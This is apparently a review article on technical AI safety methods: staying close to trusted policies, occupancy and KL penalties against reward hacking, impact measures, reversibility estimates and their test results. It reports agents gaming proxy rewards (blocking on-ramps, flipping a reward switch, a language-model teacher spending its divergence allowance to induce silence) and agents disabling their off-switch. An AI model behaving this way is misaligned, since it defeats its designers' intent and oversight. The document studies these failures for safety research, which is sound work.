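Cohen is also a co-author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that estimates the probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of its instructions. It can then reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. If interpretations with a combined weight of 10% imply certain harm, a 5% limit on risk would block the action. An unlikely interpretation can't block every action by itself, which makes paralysis less likely, but a disaster predicted only by an interpretation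 with a weight of one in a million would barely affect the estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds safety margins for errors in the approximate posterior and recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large.

Cohen and Hutter also show, in a corollary they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues later argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that keeping an agent close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy, a common way of applying this principle, becomes unreliable for advanced agents.

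## Does staying close to a trusted policy prevent reward hacking?

An agent hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated reward but does worse at what its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The designers want shorter journeys, but they reward the cars for higher average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moves freely and the average speed rises, while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

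Average speed is a reasonable measure of ordinary driving, where faster traffic means shorter journeys. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the designers are unlikely to notice the measure's flaw by observing ordinary driving. Optimisation finds the flaw because it selects behaviour that the stated reward overrates. An offline agent similarly picks actions with overestimated values, but here the error is in the reward itself. The designers' measure of success is therefore most reliable in familiar states, which is another advantage of staying near them.

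### How much a proxy can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues call the stated reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward. They start from a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving. Its occupancy measure, μ_base, is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the pairs the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on pairs it never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

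To measure how far a new policy π strays, they use the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Suppose the base policy spends 90% of its time in one state and 10% in another. A policy with the same proportions has a divergence of 0. A policy that spends 20% of its time in the rarer state has a divergence of 0.11, and one that spends all its time there has a divergence of 9. If a policy visits any state that the base policy never visits, its divergence is infinite. Unlike the familiarity reward log p(s), a penalty on this divergence doesn't favour a narrower range of states than the base policy visits.

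Their main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by 0.4 with a divergence of 0.25. The square root is then 0.3, so the true reward improves by at least 0.125. If the same proxy gain came with a divergence of 1, the bound would be −0.25, and the new policy might be worse than the base policy.

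The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the mean error only by changing how often it visits each state-action pair, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

This test is hard to pass when the proxy is weak. At a given divergence, no policy can improve the proxy by more than √χ². With r at 0.8, a policy must achieve over 60% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true reward, and with r at 0.3 it must achieve over 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case for every r between 0 and 1 in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. Maximising the bound still rules out reward hacking, because the base policy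 scores zero. But to do this, the designers need to know r, which depends on the true reward that they couldn't specify.

### Similar actions, different states

A simpler penalty compares the actions the learned and base policies choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can fail in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the agent administers insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. One learned policy tends to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so their actions are almost the same. But the small differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

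They also prove that almost all penalties on the average difference in actions fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but can never return, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. The base policy has a small probability of leaving the good state at each step, and the learned policy doubles it. With probabilities of 1% and 2%, for instance, the base policy leaves within 100 steps in 63% of runs and the learned policy in 87%.

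Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) penalises the divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and the trusted policy. This divergence has no simple formula in a realistic environment, so ORPO trains a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' experiences apart. ORPO uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_base for each state-action pair, and reduces the agent's reward in proportion to this ratio.

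Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, including traffic and glucose. The third was a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits some political downsides. The fourth was a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth used a language model, with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

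The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty weight tested. Both penalties use chi-squared divergence.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
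| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent | not run |

Every agent without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. The penalty on states and actions prevented this. It closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose environment, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. The action penalty didn't help in either of those two environments.

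Results also depend on whether the penalty covers states, actions or both, and on which divergence it uses. A penalty based on states alone reached only −2.18 in traffic, well below the result with the action penalty. KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ_base, usually did somewhat worse than chi-squared. In the tomato gridworld, KL divergence applied to states and actions reached 6.86.

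These results also depend on choosing the penalty weight that gives the highest true reward. Designers can't do this in practice because they don't observe the true reward, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

### Unprecedented states that the penalty misses

In theory, ORPO's penalty is infinite for any state-action pair that the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still visited such pairs. The discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training, so its estimates of the ratio were poor. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no unvisited pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare events.

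They also propose a different objective. Instead of relying on one proxy, their agent assumes the least favourable reward function that still has a correlation of r with it. This gives a sharper bound on the true gain:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with r at 0.8, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.125 to 0.14. Liu and colleagues' policies also had better worst-case rewards than ORPO in the experiments. However, they left a run out of the reward calculation if it entered pairs that the base policy had never visited, and reported the frequency of those pairs separately. The reward figures therefore don't cover the unprecedented situations that matter most for safety.

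### Good and bad novelty at the same distance

A useful penalty has to stop the agent from hacking while still letting it improve. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty weight could do both in four gridworlds. They trained three kinds of policy for each gridworld. The frozen policy learned in a safe version that gave it no opportunity to hack, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full version, and the intended policy learned from the true reward.

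They then gave each policy a score of J − λD, where J is its observed reward, D is the distance between its occupancy measure and that of the frozen policy, and λ is the penalty weight. A weight is suitable only if the intended policy scores higher than both others.

Suppose the frozen policy has an observed reward of 10. The intended policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 4. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 4/2 = 2, and it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 16/2 = 8, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work. If the hacking policy were no farther away than the intended one, no weight could work, because the hacking policy also earns more observed reward.

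The table gives the percentage of ten training runs for which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues turned the learned action values into policies in two ways. The softmax policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, while the ε-greedy policy chooses the highest-valued action, except 5% of the time, when it acts at random.

| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
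|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, which give a reward of 1 each, and avoid rocks, which give -1 each. In the full version, it can flip a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock to 10. That reward is so high that only a heavy penalty for moving away from the trusted policy deters the hack, and such a penalty also prevents the agent from getting better at collecting diamonds. Absent Supervisor may be easier because the agent already learns to avoid a forbidden shortcut in the safe version, so the trusted policy is close to the intended one.

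Like the pessimistic agent's rule, a distance penalty penalizes helpful and harmful novelties alike. Suppose a hospital used to spend 0.1% of its time in a certain kind of state and now spends 10%. The chi-squared divergence is about 9.8 whether the hospital is giving a new vaccine or falsifying its records. Only the reward can separate the two cases, and designers added the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward.

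This test is limited because Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty. Training might find another policy that improves on the frozen policy without hacking, even if it falls short of the intended one. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering agent clearly beat its base policy, although its environment and reference policy differed from those in this test. But finding a suitable penalty weight for each run doesn't mean that one weight works for all of them.

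Opryshko and colleagues' own method filters the agent's training data instead of penalising distance. For each surprising new experience, it predicts the policy the agent would have after learning from it and the policy it would have after ignoring it. It rejects the experience if its current estimates rate the first policy lower. Across the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data without hacking, and it will not reject a hack that its estimates already favour.

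### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Designers often can't compute what a trusted person would do in every situation, but they can train an imitator to predict it, then penalise the agent for diverging from the imitator, as measured by KL(agent‖imitator). Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty becomes unreliable in unprecedented situations, even with an ideal imitator.

An imitator trained on what people do may still give some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose physicians would never prescribe a certain combination of drugs in a new epidemic. The imitator has no data from such an epidemic and gives the combination a probability of 0.1%. If an agent always prescribes it at that point, the penalty is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The agent's divergence from the physicians is infinite, because they would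 never prescribe the combination.

Their theorem concerns an imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, halving a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator and any event that has never happened.
2. Construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
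3. Before the event, no data can distinguish the two. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. After the event, the agent can switch to the twin's behaviour for a total penalty of at most Δ bits, no matter how long it continues.

The extra program must describe the event, the reward function and a number that Cohen and colleagues find harder to interpret. If all three are simple, the penalty is small even for behavior the demonstrator would never show. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem relies on a similar twin, but there the twin makes a pessimistic agent more cautious.

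Training the imitator on more data barely helps. As it learns, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a small penalty exists. This is dangerous only if the agent can find that policy and near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Also, real neural networks are not ideal imitators.

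Changing the measure of distance isn't an easy solution. If designers limit total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A chi-squared penalty penalises rare actions more heavily. In the epidemic example, the penalty is about 32 instead of 6.9 if it uses √χ², but it is still determined by the imitator's estimate of 0.1%.

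### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it more when the student's replies had a more positive tone, scored from 0 to 1. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy.

They first tried a fixed penalty for each token, a word or piece of a word. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, it effectively ignored the penalty. A penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning much. So they gave each agent a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

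An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the agents learned to exploit this by saying nothing. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which then took little more to continue. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole allowance trying to do the same, but couldn't make the silence as reliable. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the base model's conversations in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% with the 20-nat agents.

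A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly give no answer in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. They infer that the agent was farther from human teachers than from the model that imitates those teachers. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't measure the distance from real teachers.

Longer conversations didn't make silence less frequent, even though the same limit allowed less divergence per token. Designers should therefore consider total divergence, not just the average per token.

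The evidence comes from only six agents, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can use a small allowance to push an imitator into simple behaviour. The experiment didn't test the effect of unprecedented events, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

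The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator takes action A 70% of the time and B 10% of the time, and asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time.

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, no agent within that limit can take it either. Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

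Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. An ensemble might approximate it but could again leave out the model that matters. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent the agent from finding better methods that no human would use.

### What a penalty on text leaves out

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. In June 2026, Opryshko and colleagues still described staying near a trusted reference as a common defence against reward hacking. Neither paper surveys how developers trained their models in 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how widely the penalty is still used.

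Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a model that only writes a response to a prompt, a penalty on text is equivalent to a penalty on states, because the model doesn't influence which prompt it receives. With KL divergence, the equivalence also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because the state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce it.

Penalizing unusual wording can differ from penalizing unusual states when a language model's text affects other things. Suppose a model orders a hospital's supplies and asks for slightly less than usual each week. Every order looks almost normal, but the shelves gradually empty. The wording penalty compares each order with what the base model would have written and has no term for the stock on the shelves. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge as developers train language models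 to use tools or hold longer conversations. An occupancy penalty could account for the stock, but its discriminator would need data on current stock levels and enough records of normal levels for comparison.

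## How does familiarity compare with low impact and reversibility?

Suppose again that an agent slowly empties a hospital's shelves. A familiarity reward compares the shelves with past records. An impact measure, which penalises the difference an agent makes to the world, compares them with a baseline, such as how they looked on the agent's first day. A reversibility criterion depends on whether the agent could still refill them.

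Familiarity, low impact and reversibility don't require a list of permitted changes, which whitelisting does require, but they penalise different actions. In experiments, some impact measures have also made agents interfere with people, which is one of the main worries about a familiarity reward.

### Counting lost options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) build an impact measure from a baseline state s′ and a deviation measure d, which gives how much the actual state s differs from the baseline. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d(s; s′), where β sets the weight of the penalty.

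A simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, only the probability of ever getting there matters. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), so it is a reversibility criterion.

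This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. If a task requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent incurs the full penalty by doing it. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to be careful with the rest of the kitchen.

Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has closed off:

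d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here x runs over the states in S, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, which gives eight states. With γ at 1, an agent in a room of whole vases can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 for two broken vases and 0.875 for three, while the unreachability penalty is 1 in each case.

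Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can still move it later. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

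### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures lost options through other goals that the agent might have had. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Its reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a.

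Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing now. An action that changes these values to 7 and 8 has a total change of 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing this by the original total of 16 gives about 0.31, and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a reward penalty of about 0.21.

Random goals can help because a harmful action often makes many goals harder at once. Spilled paint affects every goal that needs a clean floor, perhaps including the one the designers forgot to specify. In the gridworld with the box, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

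AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. Disabling its off-switch would preserve its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In their test, agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

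### Learning what can be undone

Calculating reachability requires a good model of the environment. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that standard reinforcement learning agents lack a model good enough to judge whether they can reverse an action. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) describes a way to estimate reversibility from experience by training a classifier to put randomly sampled events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible has probably happened between them.

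A vase is always whole before it is broken, so the classifier can tell with confidence which of those two states came first. It can't do this for a robot that often walks back and forth between two rooms, because the robot could have been in either room first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a version in which a score near 1 indicates an irreversible change and a score near 0.5 a reversible one. The agent can then avoid actions that score above a chosen threshold.

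The classifier learns from pairs of states within a fixed window of time, so it has trouble recognising reversals that take longer. *Learning to Undo* also criticises using one threshold for all situations, because designers must retune it for each environment. An earlier method, *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), learns a signal that changes when something irreversible happens, such as a vase breaking. It handled random noise fairly well, but noise that followed a pattern over time could interfere with it.

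These estimates also depend on what people happened to do in the data. If a hospital has painted many white wards green but never a green ward white, the classifier may treat painting a ward green as irreversible just because nobody has reversed it. Learned reversibility therefore shares some of the limits of familiarity, and its estimates are presumably least reliable in unfamiliar states.

### Three baselines

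Researchers have mainly used three baselines for impact measures:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **The inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **The stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about what makes the environment suitable for people. The starting-state baseline is appropriate if the environment is already well arranged. The inaction baseline is appropriate if processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline is appropriate if people and other processes will keep adapting to what the agent does. Of the three, only the starting-state baseline can penalise the movement of a clock's hands when the clock would have moved anyway.

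Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with the inaction baseline using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns the agent a reward of 50. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after saving it, the agent receives a penalty at every step that the vase stays whole. The agent can avoid these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action.

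Agents with relative reachability and discounting did this in the experiment. Without discounting, relative reachability avoided the problem, since removing the vase closed off no options and so incurred no penalty. All the penalties with a stepwise baseline avoided it too, because they penalise the rescue only once, when it happens.

However, the stepwise baseline can fail to penalize delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. Immediately afterwards, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. When it breaks a few steps later, doing nothing at that moment would not have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too and the agent is not penalized for the damage.

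One solution is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent receives a penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

Rollouts don't solve the problem completely. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the stepwise penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door, even though offsetting would be useful here.

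Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start and rewarding the agent in every state where the task's result still holds, such as those where the rescued vase is whole. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They also note that many tasks have no clear end, and conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

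### Keeping someone from their lunch

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a formal test for interference. It starts from a baseline policy π′, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. It then sets the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux added for safety. The value of a policy π from the starting state s₀ is

W_π(s₀) = E[Σ_k γ^k r_aux(s_k)]

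where s_k is the state after k steps. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int satisfies

W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In other words, an agent with no task could earn more by departing from the default than by letting events take their course.

For example, suppose a person is about to eat some food. There are two states, one with the food there and one with it gone, and the food can't be restored once it is gone. The auxiliary reward depends on how easily the agent could reach a future goal, chosen at random from the two states. With a discount of 0.9, keeping the food scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on average, while letting the person eat it scores 0.5. The agent therefore does better by preventing the meal, unless the "food gone" state is at least ten times as likely to be the future goal.

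The proposed solution is to reward the agent only for future tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline policy. If the food would be gone by default, the agent gains nothing from saving it. In deterministic environments, this provably removes the incentive to interfere.

The comparison is harder when events are random. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of entering a room and knocking over a vase. An agent should let the visitor pass in that 10% of cases, but shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it would have to compare its actions with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average across occasions. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulation.

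The Sushi gridworld, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, tests for this kind of interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The table shows what the agent learned to do with each combination of deviation measure and baseline.

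| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the dish | Left the dish | Left the dish |
| Relative reachability | Took the dish | Left the dish | Left the dish |
| Attainable utility | Took the dish | Left the dish | Left the dish |

With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility gave the agent a reason to keep the dish available. Unreachability did not, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state. Its penalty was always at its maximum, so the agent behaved much like one with no penalty, which usually avoided interfering.

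Since both routes were equally short, even a slight preference could have decided this test. In the 2020 version by Krakovna and colleagues, the route that interfered was longer. An agent rewarded for all future tasks still took the dish in every episode, while one rewarded only for tasks possible by default never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the two agents took the dish 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively. The researchers used the highest penalty weight that still let the agent do its task, so a lower weight might have caused less interference.

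Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in another small test, where a pallet was moving towards a person. AUP with a starting-state baseline made the agent stop the pallet, but with other baselines the agent let it pass. Because these gridworlds are designed to expose particular incentives, they show that a caution penalty can cause interference, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

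### When familiarity works like a starting state

A familiarity reward with a fixed reference can be exactly equivalent to a penalty with a starting-state baseline. Suppose the reference distribution p is a bell curve centred on the starting state s₀, with standard deviation σ. Then

log p(s) = constant − (s − s₀)² / (2σ²)

so the agent pays for the squared distance from where it started. If a ward starts at 20°C and σ is 2°C, a rise to 24°C costs 2 units of reward at every step, whatever caused it.

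Some existing methods use nearly the same reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a safe exploration method that trains a second policy to reset the environment. This policy earns reward for reaching states that are likely under the distribution of starting states, so it has a familiarity reward with a fixed reference.

The two approaches differ when the reference covers many kinds of state. If the ward is usually 20°C by day and 16°C by night, a starting-state baseline set at noon penalises the normal night temperature, but a reference learned from a year of readings doesn't, because both temperatures are common. In the Sushi gridworld, records from a busy restaurant would show many people eating and few robots taking dishes off the belt. A familiarity reward based on those records might encourage the agent to leave the dish alone, whereas a starting-state baseline encouraged it to interfere.

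A fixed reference can also be out of date. A starting-state baseline gives no penalty when the agent begins. But if an agent is rewarded for familiarity and its data come from before a hospital was rebuilt, the whole building may be unfamiliar on the agent's first day there. The agent could then earn more reward by restoring the old conditions, even if the hospital was rebuilt long before it arrived.

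One clear advantage of familiarity over inaction baselines is that designers don't have to decide what "doing nothing" means. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car probably leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that, if a crash is the default, an impact measure may not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. In the hospital, an agent that orders nothing leaves the shelves empty, so an inaction baseline could treat a shortage as normal. Crashes and shortages would be unfamiliar to an agent trained on records of ordinary driving and well-stocked shelves.

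### Four cases

The table compares the three approaches in a few simple cases. For this comparison, the familiarity reference is fixed and based on ordinary life. The impact measure is relative reachability with a stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, and the reversibility criterion penalises the agent if it can't get back to the state before its action.

| Case | Familiarity | Low impact | Reversibility |
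|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a vase, and broken vases are common in its data | Little or no penalty | Penalty, because the vase would otherwise be whole | Maximum penalty |
| The agent uses a harmless new tool | Penalty while the tool is there | Little or no penalty | Little or no penalty if it can put the tool away |
| The agent cooks an egg | Little or no penalty | Some penalty, which the task reward may outweigh | Maximum penalty |
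| The agent swaps all the ward signs for an hour, which has never happened before | Large penalty | Small penalty | Little or no penalty |

Familiarity fails to penalise the broken vase, because broken vases are common, and wrongly penalises the harmless tool because it is new. Reversibility correctly penalises the broken vase, but it penalises eating an ordinary breakfast just as severely, because neither can be undone.

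Low impact handles the first three cases best, provided the agent can predict what would have happened otherwise. It is weaker on the ward signs. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove why AUP, too, penalises easily reversed actions only lightly. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between the states by at most

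(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.97 and k at 10, the limit is about 8.8, compared with a maximum of about 33.3. If the agent can swap the signs back in one step, the limit is 1. Such a low limit is reasonable for a crate the agent moves out of the way and later returns. But visitors can get lost in the hour before the signs go back, and AUP would penalise this only if it affected the auxiliary goals. A familiarity reward would penalise the swapped signs directly, as long as its model of the data includes signs.

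Adding the penalties together would cover both the vase and the signs, but would also make the agent more reluctant to use the tool or cook the egg. None of the criteria distinguishes good changes from bad ones by itself. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalised for the total mass of its waste. It might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more harmless waste. A familiarity reward would instead favour whichever waste was more common in the data, which might also be the toxic one.

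### Tests in a changing world

Most of the evidence so far comes from gridworlds where only a few things can move or change. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the grid. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, but the researchers measure how much the agent disrupts them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

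Turner and colleagues tested AUP in this environment with just one auxiliary reward. They generated it by training a small neural network to compress scenes from random exploration into a single number. They also tested a penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The table compares agents under each penalty with an agent that had none.

| Task | AUP: disruption of green patterns | AUP: task reward | Starting-state penalty |
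|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 27.8% of the unpenalised agent's | Higher than the unpenalised agent's | Little disruption, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same | Much less disruption than AUP, but less reward |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less disruption than AUP, but less reward |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | Usually no reward |

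The starting-state penalty protected green patterns well when nothing else was changing. It failed on the level with spawners, where new cells kept appearing whatever the agent did. AUP worked there, though its benefits varied considerably across the other tasks. Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the levels it trained on, so these results don't show how well the agents would do on new ones.

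The penalty weight also matters. In SafeLife, a large enough weight made the AUP agent stop moving altogether. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so designers who gradually lower the weight until the agent starts working could go straight from an inactive agent to an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the method still requires some way to recognise those outcomes.

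Wainwright and Eckersley's results come closest of these to testing a fixed reference in a changing world. They penalized the agent for every cell that changed from its starting value and cancelled the penalty if the agent changed the cell back. On levels where the agent had to remove patterns near spawners, they measured disruption on a scale with a maximum of roughly 1. Even an agent that did nothing to the yellow cells would score about 0.1, because those cells change at random.

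| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent disturbed slightly fewer green cells but destroyed most of the yellow ones. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty encouraged it to remove new patterns and bring the grid closer to its starting state. With a penalty of 1.5, it almost stopped working on the task and no longer destroyed the yellow cells.

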